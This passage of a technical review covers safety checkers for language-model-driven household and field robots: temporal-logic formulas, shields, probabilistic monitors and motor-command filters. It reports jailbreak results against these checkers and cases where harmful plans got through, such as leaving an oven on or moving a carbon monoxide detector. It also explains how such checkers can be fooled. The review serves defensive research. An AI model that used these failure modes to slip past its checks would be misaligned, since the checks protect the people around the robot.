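The first tests used the 70 harmful requests from RoboGuard's own benchmark, disguised with RoboPAIR. The developers then repeated the attacks with an attacker who could see each system's internal decisions. They also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which combined ordinary chores with one harmful request. To handle these correctly, a system had to complete every safe part and leave out the harmful part, or refuse if the whole instruction was harmful.

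| System | RoboGuard's benchmark: successful attacks | Same, attacker sees decisions | Longer instructions: successful attacks | Longer instructions: handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 98.57% | – | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| One plan with a judge | 4.29% | 5.71% | 14.43% | 18.56% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 10.00% | 9.28% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 8.57% | 5.15% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 83.51% |

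RoboGuard's 5.71 per cent is four successful attacks out of 70, and its 10.00 per cent is seven. RuleGraph had no successful attacks, but even if the 70 requests were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent. The results also describe plans, not actions by a robot. A language model labelled the plans, and people checked the labels.

The large difference on the longer instructions doesn't mean RuleGraph was five times safer. Since RoboGuard can only accept or reject a whole plan, most of its correct results were probably refusals of entirely harmful instructions. RuleGraph was built for mixed instructions, and its developers wrote the test.

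Dividing the instruction seems to account for most of RuleGraph's advantage. When the developers kept that step but used one plan for all the rules instead of a separate plan for each, the system still handled 67.01 per cent of instructions correctly. Two of the 97 attacks succeeded. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate harmless set, so it wasn't preventing attacks by refusing everything.

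### The reversed oven rule

One of the longer instructions asked the robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and to leave the oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's rule writer produced this formula:

G ¬switchoff(oven)

The formula means "never switch the oven off". The dangerous plan satisfied it because the robot turned the oven on and left it on. RoboGuard's automaton correctly accepted the plan, and the theorem about RoboGuard's second stage held. With this formula, RoboGuard would have rejected a plan to turn the oven off.

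A better rule would be G (switchon(oven) → F switchoff(oven)), which requires the robot to turn the oven off before the plan ends. The automatic tests described earlier would not have caught the reversed formula, but a householder reading it in English probably would have.

SafePlan detected the danger and rejected the whole instruction, including the harmless request about the mitt. RuleGraph rejected only the part about the oven and planned to put the mitt on the counter.

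In another case, the attacker wanted the robot to move a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet to a closet shelf, which would disable the detector. RoboGuard's formulas forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and they required the robot to put the detector on the shelf after picking it up. The paper doesn't explain how this requirement arose, given that RoboGuard's rule writer isn't supposed to see the user's instruction. SafePlan accepted the request as a routine inspection, and RuleGraph refused it.

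### Formulas or repeated judgements

RuleGraph's developers traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to an incorrect formula. They see this as a reason to spread safety decisions over several stages, so that one stage can catch another's mistake. Hamed Hassani, one of RoboGuard's developers, similarly says in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that "[s]afety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end."

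But RuleGraph's stages are not fully independent, because they all use the same language model, which may make the same mistake at several stages. If the model wrongly approves a harmful part of an instruction, the next stage may drop the rule that forbids that part, because the rule would make an approved part impossible to carry out. There is no proven limit on how often this could happen, and RuleGraph's developers don't claim that it can prevent every attack.

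RuleGraph also needs many more model calls than RoboGuard, which makes one call to write its formulas. In the living-room example, RuleGraph had to write and judge at least five plans. The developers report no running times, but a robot would probably wait much longer for RuleGraph's answer.

RoboGuard's advantage is that its errors are confined to the formulas, which people can read before the robot acts. Once the formulas are correct, no wording of a request can change which plans the automaton accepts. This matters most in a home or laboratory where the worst dangers are known and the rules seldom change. RuleGraph is more useful where requests are varied and a rule must depend on the situation. For example, RuleGraph can let the robot touch a person unless the robot is holding a knife, whereas RoboGuard may forbid going near the person at all.

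As with RoboSafe, operators could add a few approved formulas and have an automaton check the plans that RuleGraph writes against them. Even if RuleGraph's models all overlooked the oven, an approved formula about it would make the automaton reject a plan that left it on. RuleGraph's developers did not test this combination.

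## Actions that cannot be undone

A checker that blocks only the step that would break a rule can act too late. Suppose a hot pan must never end up on the floor, and a one-armed robot has lifted the pan out of the oven without first clearing a place to put it. The robot hasn't broken the rule yet, but it will drop the pan when its gripper overheats, and the checker can no longer prevent that. The checker should have blocked the lift because there was nowhere clear to put the pan.

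Software agents take irreversible actions less often than robots do. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a program can often use its logs to return to an earlier state, although some transactions are final. A failed physical action may move objects, damage materials and use up supplies, and it leaves no complete record from which to restore them.

### States the robot can still get out of

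The pan example has seven states. The robot can put the pan down only on a heatproof mat, and it can't clear the mat while its one arm is holding the pan.

| State | Description | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Pan in oven, mat clear | Ready (wait), Carrying (lift the pan) |
| Cluttered | Pan in oven, mat covered | Cluttered (wait), Ready (clear the mat), Stuck (lift the pan) |
| Carrying | Pan in gripper, mat clear | Done (put the pan down) |
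| Done | Pan on mat | Done |
| Stuck | Pan in gripper, mat covered | Overheating (keep holding) |
| Overheating | Gripper failing, mat covered | Dropped |
| Dropped | Pan on floor | Dropped |

Only Dropped breaks the rule. To find the states from which the robot can still avoid it, a program works backwards:

1. Mark Dropped as lost.
2. Overheating leads only to Dropped, so mark it too.
3. Stuck leads only to Overheating, so mark it as well.
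4. Every remaining state has at least one move to an unmarked state, so stop.

The unmarked states (Ready, Cluttered, Carrying and Done) are recoverable. A checker that allows only moves into recoverable states prevents the robot from lifting the pan while the mat is covered. It intervenes two steps before the pan would fall, when the robot can still clear the mat.

In general, let S₀ be the set of states that break no rule. The program then computes

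Sᵢ₊₁ = the states in Sᵢ from which some action is sure to lead to a state in Sᵢ

and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. With finitely many states, it always finishes.

The rule's automaton records only whether the pan has reached the floor, so it doesn't distinguish Ready from Overheating. Safety Chip won't let a planner finish while the stove is on, but by the time the planner tries to finish, the robot may have no way back to the stove. The backward computation therefore needs a model of what the robot can physically do, including the limits imposed by its single arm and its gripper.

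### Braking while the checker decides

Whether a moving robot's state is recoverable depends on its speed. A robot travelling at speed v that can slow down at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 1.5 m/s, with a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², that is 0.75 m, so the robot can stop in time if someone steps out two metres ahead.

Now suppose the robot keeps moving while a checker spends two seconds deciding whether to stop. It covers 3 m in that time, so it hits the person before the checker has answered. Including braking, it would have needed 3.75 m. For a check that lasts T seconds and a clear distance d, the speed has to satisfy

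vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

If a check takes two seconds and the robot has two metres of clear floor, its speed limit is about 0.87 m/s. Checks can take longer, since CORE's image model took about four seconds. The alternative to limiting speed is to brake first and consult the checker afterwards.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, which handles the delay in a large language model's response for drones and other fast-moving robots. A small model compares each observation with records of ordinary operation, 20 times a second. If it finds nothing similar, the large model decides whether the robot should carry on or use a fallback, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, the controller keeps the robot on a path from which it can still carry out any of the available plans. It does this for the longest time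 the large model should need, which Sinha and colleagues estimate in advance. If a slow network delays the answer beyond that, the robot is no longer guaranteed to have every plan available.

FORTRESS, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), does more of the slow work before an emergency by having models suggest fallback destinations and identify dangerous regions. When an emergency occurs, the robot only has to compute a route.

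### When stopping is not safe

Braking helps only if the robot is safe once it has stopped. Often it isn't.

| Situation | If the robot simply stops | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hot pan in the gripper | The gripper may fail, or someone may touch the pan | Put the pan on the mat, then stop |
| Lit stove | The stove burns unattended | Turn the stove off, then stop |
| Vehicle in a junction | Crossing traffic may hit it | Leave the junction, then stop |

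Besides prohibitions, engineers need to specify a fallback for every state the robot may enter. Each fallback has to end in a state where the robot can remain without breaking a rule, and the checker has to refuse any action that leads to a state without a fallback. Before the robot lights the stove, for example, the checker should confirm that the robot has enough battery to come back and turn the stove off.

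The engineers also have to test each fallback on the robot, from awkward starting points such as a pan half out of the oven. Carrying, for example, is recoverable only because the robot can put the pan down. If the gripper sometimes jams while putting it down, the table is wrong and so is every decision based on it. Each fallback also has to work without the planner.

### Permission before an irreversible act

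Some actions cannot be reversed, so the checker has to complete all its checks before the robot acts. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out how to do this for a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed Moon base. In one task, the rover has to replace a failed power module. The spare listed in its records is also broken, and the only working modules are in equipment that is switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth.

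Under one definition, an action is irreversible if, once it has changed the state, no sequence of the robot's reversible actions can restore the earlier state. This depends on the robot's abilities, so damaging a connector is irreversible for a rover that can't replace it, even if a crew could.

The system applies a different test to each kind of action:

- **Reversible actions** may run unless the system knows that one of their preconditions is false. The rover can reach for a spare where the records place it, because an empty shelf costs only time.
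- **Irreversible actions** may run only when the system has verified every precondition.

Permission is one of these preconditions, and the rover can verify it only by asking Earth. A reply takes about 308 seconds, so if Earth will drop below the horizon in 925 seconds, the rover has to ask within the first 616 seconds. If it can no longer get permission and has no other way to finish the task, it stops and reports which action it could not take.

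The planner, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposed an irreversible action with an unverified precondition 19 times in 58 runs, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The system withheld all 23, and no run contained a hazardous action. In 36 comparison runs, a more permissive system allowed irreversible actions unless a precondition was known to be false. It carried out all 21 proposals with unverified preconditions, and eight of those actions were hazardous. Six of the eight put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

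In 17 of 19 cases, the extra check only required the rover to read a serial number, which took 5.7 seconds. When the rover also verified the preconditions of reversible actions, the median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest run of the same task, compared with 1.10 times when it verified only irreversible actions. These figures leave out the planner's thinking time.

Huang and colleagues prove that no irreversible action runs when its precondition is false, whatever the planner proposes, as long as the sensors' definite readings are correct. But they classify actions as reversible or irreversible based only on what happens when the action succeeds. Carrying a glass counts as reversible because the robot can carry it back, even though the robot can't repair the glass if it drops it. A household system would have to include such failures among an action's possible results.

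*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts software agents' actions into five classes of reversibility and by default has the agent ask a person before taking any action in the last three. It also warns that an action may hurt someone before anybody can compensate for it. If a robot spills hot soup on someone, for example, mopping it up does not undo the burn.

### Shields as a game against the environment

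The table of pan states assumes that only the robot changes anything. In a real kitchen, someone may put a chopping board on the mat just as the robot lifts the pan. Lifting the pan from Ready would then lead to either Carrying or Stuck.

Computer scientists treat this as a game between the robot and its environment. The robot chooses an action, and the environment then makes any move that the model allows. A state is recoverable only if the robot has an action that leads to a recoverable state whatever the environment does. The Ready state is still recoverable because the robot can wait. But the checker can no longer allow the lift, so the robot leaves dinner in the oven.

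The owner could buy a second mat, or the engineers could assume that nobody covers the mat while the robot is cooking. With that assumption, the checker would allow the lift, but its guarantee would fail if somebody forgot and covered the mat.

Shield synthesis solves this game before the robot starts work. A program computes the recoverable states and stores a permitted action for each situation that can arise. During the task, the shield checks the planner's action and replaces it with a permitted one if necessary. If the robot's starting state isn't recoverable, no shield can enforce the rules, and the engineers have to relax the rules, change the robot or assume more about its surroundings. The computation can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so the model of the robot and its surroundings has to be fairly small.

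### SafeTap

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) built such a shield for a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command, such as "trot slowly and turn left", into 17 bits. Another 20 bits describe the robot's surroundings.

| Action | Bits | Surroundings | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | Terrain (flat, rocky, slippery or soft) | 2 |
| Feet on the ground next | 4 | Slope | 5 |
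| Gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop) | 2 | Closeness of obstacles | 4 |
| Speed, from 0 to 15 | 4 | Wind | 4 |
| Turn direction | 1 | Battery level | 4 |
| Crouch | 1 | Outside disturbance, such as a push | 1 |
| Jump | 1 | | |

This allows 131,072 different actions and about a million descriptions of the surroundings. Because both numbers are finite, a program can always solve the game in principle. The rules refer directly to the values in the table:

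- G (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- G (slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)
- G (battery < 2 → ¬jump)

Other rules require the robot to slow down after moving fast and to return to a walk after a disturbance. The shield has to keep track of earlier steps to enforce these rules.

At each step, the shield receives the state of the surroundings and the proposed action. If the action is permitted, the shield passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes an action permitted in the current situation, using a function computed during synthesis. In one example, a user tells the robot to gallop forward quickly on slippery ground, and the shield substitutes a trot at moderate speed. A language model then explains the change. Rodríguez and Sánchez want the shield to preserve the user's intent where possible, but they don't define how close the substitute has to be, and the shield guarantees only that the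 substitute obeys the rules.

They tested the shield on four versions of the robot. Each row of the table covers 480 simulated runs of 20 seconds.

| Source of commands | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

As with Safety Chip, the zero violation counts follow from the shield's design, so its effect on the robot's speed is more informative. In 160 further runs with vague commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield reduced violations from 123 to none but also cut the average speed from 10.95 to 7.08.

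Rodríguez and Sánchez report that the shield takes about 0.1 of the 20 milliseconds available per step. They give 3.6 milliseconds for translating a command, which is far too short for a full call to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may average occasional calls over many steps. In longer runs, sending the explanations to the planner reduced repeated unsafe proposals by 59 per cent.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. One is that the slope changes by at most two levels per step, a limit programmed into the simulator. A real robot that walks off a kerb could meet a larger change, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

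The published example rules also do not limit how quickly the robot can slow down, so the shield could reduce the commanded speed from 15 to 3 in a single 0.02-second step. A robot that brakes at 1.5 m/s² slows by only 0.03 m/s in that time, so it would still be going too fast after the shield issued a permitted command.

Suppose a robot's speed can fall by at most two levels per step and the ground may become slippery at any moment. The shield then has to keep the speed at 5 or below even on flat, dry ground, because a robot travelling at 6 could only slow to 4, which is too fast for slippery ground. If the sensors could recognise slippery ground one step ahead, the limit would rise to 7. Rodríguez and Sánchez have so far tested SafeTap only in simulation and say that work on a physical robot is under way.

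### Predicting danger from past runs

A shield accounts for every move the model allows, however unlikely. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses past runs to estimate how likely a violation is, and intervenes when the risk is too high.

Under one of ProbGuard's household rules, the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If walking back always took two minutes, a shield could simply make the robot turn round by the eighth minute. ProbGuard is more useful when the planner's behaviour is hard to predict.

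It describes each moment by three propositions: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. It counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, a probability of about 17 per cent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

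Some possible transitions may never occur in the recorded runs, so ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that makes physical sense:

P(next state j | current state i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded transitions from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of recorded transitions from i, and kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i.

During a task, ProbGuard computes the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold, for example 0.86 when the threshold is 0.9. It can stop the robot or add a warning to the planner's prompt, but the planner may ignore the warning.

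For the household tests, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot, and ProbGuard learned from 30 runs of each task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the planner | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the planner prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserved most task completions. Stopping the robot at the same threshold prevented more unsafe runs, but the robot then finished only about one task in ten. The figures for stopping may also overstate its safety. If a run ends when the robot stops, it can't include a violation caused later by a stove that is still burning.

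Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But that longest warning came at a threshold of 0.7, where ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe run. At 0.5 it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of safe runs. It raised none only at 0.3, where the longest warning was 15.84 seconds. In three of the seven scenarios, that threshold gave less than a second's warning, and even the slow robot in the braking example needs a full second to stop.

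Computing a probability from scratch took about 430 milliseconds in the household tests. Storing the results in advance cut this to less than 50 milliseconds for models with up to 32 states. In the driving tests, each check took about 100 milliseconds.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated probability. With enough recorded runs, the estimate has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within 0.1 of the true value. Even that margin is wide for the stove, since with an estimate of 0.86 the true value could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, on either side of the threshold. The bound requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, a simpler estimation method with a weaker guarantee needs 185 to 1,016 runs. The tests used 30 runs, so the bound doesn't apply to them. The bound also doesn't cover mistakes in the choice of propositions.

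A jailbreak can also make ProbGuard's predictions wrong, because they are based on the planner's behavior in past runs and an attacker can make it behave differently. A shield does not depend on such predictions, because it is based on what the robot can do, regardless of what the planner tends to choose.

### Filters on the motor commands

Plan checks and shields both work with named actions or short descriptions of movement. A description such as "put the bowl on the cabinet" leaves out the glass that the robot's forearm will knock over on the way. Some robots don't produce named actions, because their vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands.

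Control barrier functions work on these commands. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

so h may fall quickly when it is large but has to level off as it approaches zero. Suppose h is the distance between the gripper and a glass, and α is 10 per second. At 10 cm the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s, at 1 cm it may approach at 0.1 m/s, and at the glass it may not move any closer. If the robot starts in a safe state and a permitted command always exists, it stays safe.

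For a heavy robot that can't change speed instantly, the function h must account for speed as well as distance. A suitable function for the robot in the braking example is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. At 1.5 m/s, h reaches zero when the obstacle is 0.75 m away, the last point at which the robot can stop before hitting it.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added such a filter, called AEGIS, to a vision-language-action model. A second model identifies the most dangerous obstacle, and the filter encloses the obstacle and the gripper in egg-shaped volumes and keeps them apart. The filter takes only 0.356 milliseconds per step. In simulated tasks with obstacles, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 17 to 69 per cent when the robot could both move and turn its gripper. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions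 to errors in identifying or locating the obstacle and to contact with parts of the arm that the filter didn't protect.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection to the whole arm and any object it is holding. They compared their filter with AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs.

| Protection | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
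| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Gripper only (AEGIS) | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Preventing collisions with the held object, as well as the arm, made a large difference. A robot carrying a long-handled pan can hit someone with the handle even if its arm stays clear. In a test on a real arm, the filter ran 150 times a second, and the robot put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way.

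The filter can't protect against an obstacle the sensors don't detect, and a fast obstacle may leave the arm too little time to move away. It also checks only the next movement, so it can stop the arm in front of an obstacle when the task needs a different route. Wilkinson and colleagues saw this particularly when the robot was holding something. If the object is a hot pan, the filter prevents a collision but leaves the robot with the same problem as in the Stuck state.

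Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm from a moving obstacle. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent of runs. On a real arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. But when the filter finds no permitted command, it lets the original one through, which removes the protection when a collision is hardest to avoid. A tested fallback, such as backing away along the path the arm has just taken, would be safer. The filter should also report the blockage to the planner, which can then look for another route.

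## When the robot misperceives its surroundings

A correct formula can't protect people reliably if the robot is wrong about which of its propositions are true. If the camera misses a child behind the sofa, a robot with a rule against holding a knife near children can still walk past the child with the knife, and the checker's log will show no violation. RoboGuard has the same weakness because it writes its formulas from the robot's world model.

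### Silent failures and needless stops

Many planning systems treat any fact not known to be true as false. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, call this the closed-world assumption. When a robot fails to detect an object, such a system treats the corresponding proposition as false. If a rule forbids an action when that proposition is true, the rule no longer blocks the action, and no one notices. If a rule allows an action only when the proposition is true, the robot refuses to act, and the owner will probably notice.

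| Error | Rule that fails silently | Rule that stops the robot needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Object missed | No knives near children (child missed) | Hand scissors only to an adult (adult missed) |
| Object mislabelled | Never pour bleach into a cup (bleach labelled "water") | No knives near children (doll labelled "child") |
| Object misplaced | Never carry water over the laptop (robot crosses its true position) | The same rule (robot avoids an empty part of the table) |
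| Map out of date | Don't leave while the stove is on (someone has just lit it) | Stay out of occupied rooms (the person has left) |
| Property not measured | Never pour cleaning products into a cup (kettle holds descaler) | Pour only what is known to be water (kettle holds water) |

The first kettle rule lets the robot pour unless it has classified the liquid as dangerous, while the second makes it refuse unless it has classified the liquid as safe. The second form is better for serious dangers, but it still fails if the system mislabels the descaler as water.

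Language models that judge risk can also miss hazards that the robot has failed to perceive. In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026), the risk predictor is a language model prompted to use only relations stated in the scene graph, without common-sense reasoning beyond it. This discourages the model from inventing hazards, but a hazard missing from the graph raises no warning.

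A wrong reading can also have lasting effects, because the automaton's state carries over from one step to the next. Under the earlier rule about visiting the living room before the bathroom, if the system misidentifies a single image of the hall as the living room, the automaton moves to Released and stays there. If the system misses a real visit to the living room, the automaton stays in Waiting, and the checker keeps blocking entry to the bathroom.

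Errors can also arise between the sensors and the checker. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies which formulas a monitor can still judge correctly when observations are repeated, lost, swapped or changed on the way. Repeated observations don't affect the monitor's judgement of the bathroom rule. But if the robot enters the bathroom first and the two observations are swapped, the forbidden visit looks like a permitted one. A rule that uses "next", such as the one about shutting the fridge, can be misjudged even when observations are only repeated.

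### Twenty checks

Suppose a detector misses a person in 5 per cent of checks, and the robot makes 20 checks while someone is in its way. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector misses the person at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

In practice, errors are often correlated because successive images look much the same. In an extreme case, 5 people in 100 stand where the camera can't make them out, and the detector misses them in all 20 checks but never misses anyone else. Each check still has a 5 per cent error rate, but the chance of at least one miss in a run is 5 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if errors were independent. However, in every run with a miss, the robot never detects the person at all.

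If a single miss can cause harm, independent errors are worse than correlated ones. The reverse is true if the checker stops the robot when any of the last three checks has detected a person. All three checks would miss a person in only one in 8,000 cases (0.05³) if their errors were independent, but in 5 per cent of cases if they were fully correlated. Taking more pictures from the same place wouldn't help then, so the robot would need a different view or another kind of sensor.

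Remembering detections also increases false alarms. If each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting someone who isn't there, the chance of at least one false detection in three checks is about 14 per cent.

### A third truth value

A system can mark a proposition as "unknown" instead of guessing whether it is true. The logician Stephen Kleene worked out how such a value combines with true and false. *3vLTL* (2023) presents a tool that builds automata for LTL formulas with three truth values.

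*RobTL* (2022) treats a comparison involving a measured quantity as unknown if the threshold lies inside the confidence interval of the estimate. For example, take the proposition that a person is at least 2 m away. It counts as true if the robot estimates the distance as 3 m, give or take 0.5 m, but as unknown if the estimate is 2.3 m with the same uncertainty.

In Kleene's logic, "p and q" is false if either part is false, and "p or q" is true if either part is true, even if the other part is unknown. Take the rule that the robot may pour from the kettle only if it contains water:

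G (pour-kettle → water-in-kettle)

While the robot isn't pouring, the rule holds whatever is in the kettle. If the planner proposes pouring and the kettle's contents are unknown, the rule's result is unknown too, and a cautious checker refuses the action. The missing information therefore stops the robot only when the result depends on it.

For rules that depend on the past, the checker can track every state the automaton might be in. If the robot passes through a room that may have been the living room, the automaton could be in Waiting or Released. The checker blocks the robot from entering the bathroom as long as Waiting is possible. Once the robot has definitely visited the living room, only Released is possible.

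Kleene's rules can be more cautious than necessary. "The stove is on or the stove is not on" is always true, but Kleene's rules evaluate it as unknown when the state of the stove is unknown. A program could avoid this by trying both truth values for each unknown proposition, but the number of combinations doubles with each one.

Some uncertainty goes away as more observations arrive. In *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), observations represent the monitor's partial knowledge, so a late message can settle an open question. *Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors* (2022) likewise separates "not enough information yet" from a final verdict. A robot that waits may learn whether someone will turn off the stove, but to learn what is in the kettle it has to ask someone or find another source of information.

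### Plans that work in several possible rooms

A cautious checker is useful only if the perception system can report uncertainty. Azran and colleagues point out that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually learn from images that contain the answer, so their confidence about objects outside the picture is unreliable. Azran and colleagues' system, RoVLaP, lets GPT-4.1 answer "true", "false" or "null" to a question such as "Is the cabinet currently open?"

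If "null" is the most likely answer, the system leaves its belief about that proposition unchanged. Otherwise it updates the belief using the probabilities of "true" and "false". Starting from even odds, two images that each give "true" a probability of 0.8 raise the belief to 0.94. However, the update counts nearly identical images as separate evidence, so a repeated mistake makes the system more confident in the wrong answer.

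RoVLaP then lists the most likely combinations of propositions until their total probability reaches a threshold, and looks for one plan that works for all of them. In one task, the robot has to find a bowl that may be in a closed cabinet. A planner that assumes the bowl is within reach tries to grasp it and fails. RoVLaP opens the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

Azran and colleagues compared three approaches in simulated homes, all using GPT-4.1:

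| Tasks completed | Model writes the plan | Each proposition true or false | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium tasks | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Long tasks | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

These percentages are consistent with groups of 15, 14 and 9 runs, so the samples were probably small. The percentages measure how often the robot completed its task, not how often it broke a safety rule.

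Azran and colleagues prove that the true combination is on the list if the errors in the system's beliefs add up to less than the threshold. This condition gets harder to meet as the number of propositions grows. If the system assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct value of each of 20 propositions, the errors add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the guarantee does not apply at any threshold.

### Different thresholds for different mistakes

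Tasks can also refer to probabilities directly. In Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, the map gives each landmark a probability distribution over its position and another over its type. A drone has to reach a person with supplies and avoid poles on the way:

F near-person ∧ (¬near-pole U near-person)

Each "near" proposition is true when its probability is at least 1 − δ, and the user chooses δ separately for each proposition. For the person, δ = 0.1 means that the probability that the drone is near them must be at least 90 per cent. The same value would be dangerous if used for the pole, because "not near a pole" would hold even with an 89 per cent chance of being too close. A cautious user would choose δ = 0.95 for the pole, so that a 5 per cent chance of being too close counts as near.

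The formula for this proposition also uses only the probability for the landmark most likely to be too close. If each of ten poles independently had a 4 per cent chance of being too close, none would reach the 5 per cent limit, but the chance that at least one was too close would be about 34 per cent.

The planner searches over routes, automaton states and the position uncertainty that would remain after each route, so it can choose a detour that gives the sensors a better view of a landmark. It can't predict what new images will show about a landmark's type, so the robot updates its map as it moves and replans when necessary. Kantaros and colleagues prove that the search will eventually find a plan if one exists, given a linear sensor model with known Gaussian noise. The plan satisfies the formula according to the map's probabilities, which may be wrong. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic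 Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) describes a method that also replans as the robot moves, for tasks such as visiting two regions in order when their locations are known only as probabilities.

A monitor can apply different thresholds to images too. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the monitor checks a proposition such as "the gripper is holding the object" by comparing the current camera image with reference images of that situation. A pretrained model converts the images into lists of numbers, and the proposition is true if the lists are close enough. Ordinary temporal operators then combine these propositions.

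In a simulated driving task, a threshold that balanced misses and false detections detected 83 per cent of the moments when the robot had reached its goal, and 87 per cent of its detections were correct. A threshold set to limit misses detected 93 per cent, but only 79 per cent of its detections were correct. The second threshold suits a proposition such as "child nearby", but it would be dangerous for "cup washed", because a false detection would lift the ban on using the cup.

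Kapoor and colleagues also tested the monitor on five recordings of real robots doing tasks with several stages. It scored 81.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missed and false detections, compared with 39.0 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. The monitor got the order of the stages right in four of the five recordings. Larger, newer models might do much better than Qwen2-VL-2B.

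### Safety margins and limits around objects

If the robot knows what an object is but not exactly where, it can keep a larger distance. Suppose a rule requires a distance d, the position on the map may be off by e, and a person moving at speed v was last seen t seconds ago. The robot then has to keep a distance of

d + e + vt

from the recorded position. With d = 1 m, e = 0.3 m, v = 1.5 m/s and a map two seconds old, this comes to 4.3 m, which would keep the robot out of most kitchens. If the map is only a tenth of a second old, 1.45 m is enough. No margin protects a person who isn't on the map.

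The unsafe region may also be larger than the object itself. A robot carrying water should stay out of the space above a laptop, even though nothing is there to collide with. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, derive such regions from recognised objects:

1. The system builds a three-dimensional map from 50 to 200 colour and depth images and labels each object.
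2. GPT-4o receives the name of the held object and, one at a time, the names of the objects in the scene. It answers which relative positions are unsafe, whether the robot should be more cautious near the object, and whether it may tilt what it is holding.
3. For "above the laptop", a program extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the robot's reach and encloses it in smooth, rounded volumes.
4. A control barrier function keeps the gripper out of these volumes. Near objects that call for caution, it lowers the speed at which the gripper may approach.

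A person steered a real robot arm through 40 trajectories with each kind of protection. When the arm carried a cup of water near a laptop and books, it violated a limit 59 per cent of the time without a filter and 42 per cent of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the full system, the arm violated no limits in any trajectory. But the test counted only violations of limits that the system had generated, so it couldn't show whether the system had missed a limit it needed.

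In a separate test of more than 50 limits, GPT-4o found 99 per cent of the correct limits when it answered one question at a time, but only 60 per cent of the limits it proposed were correct. When it had to produce all the limits at once, the figures fell to 78 and 29 per cent. Answering one question at a time, GPT-4o therefore rarely missed a danger but often restricted the robot needlessly.

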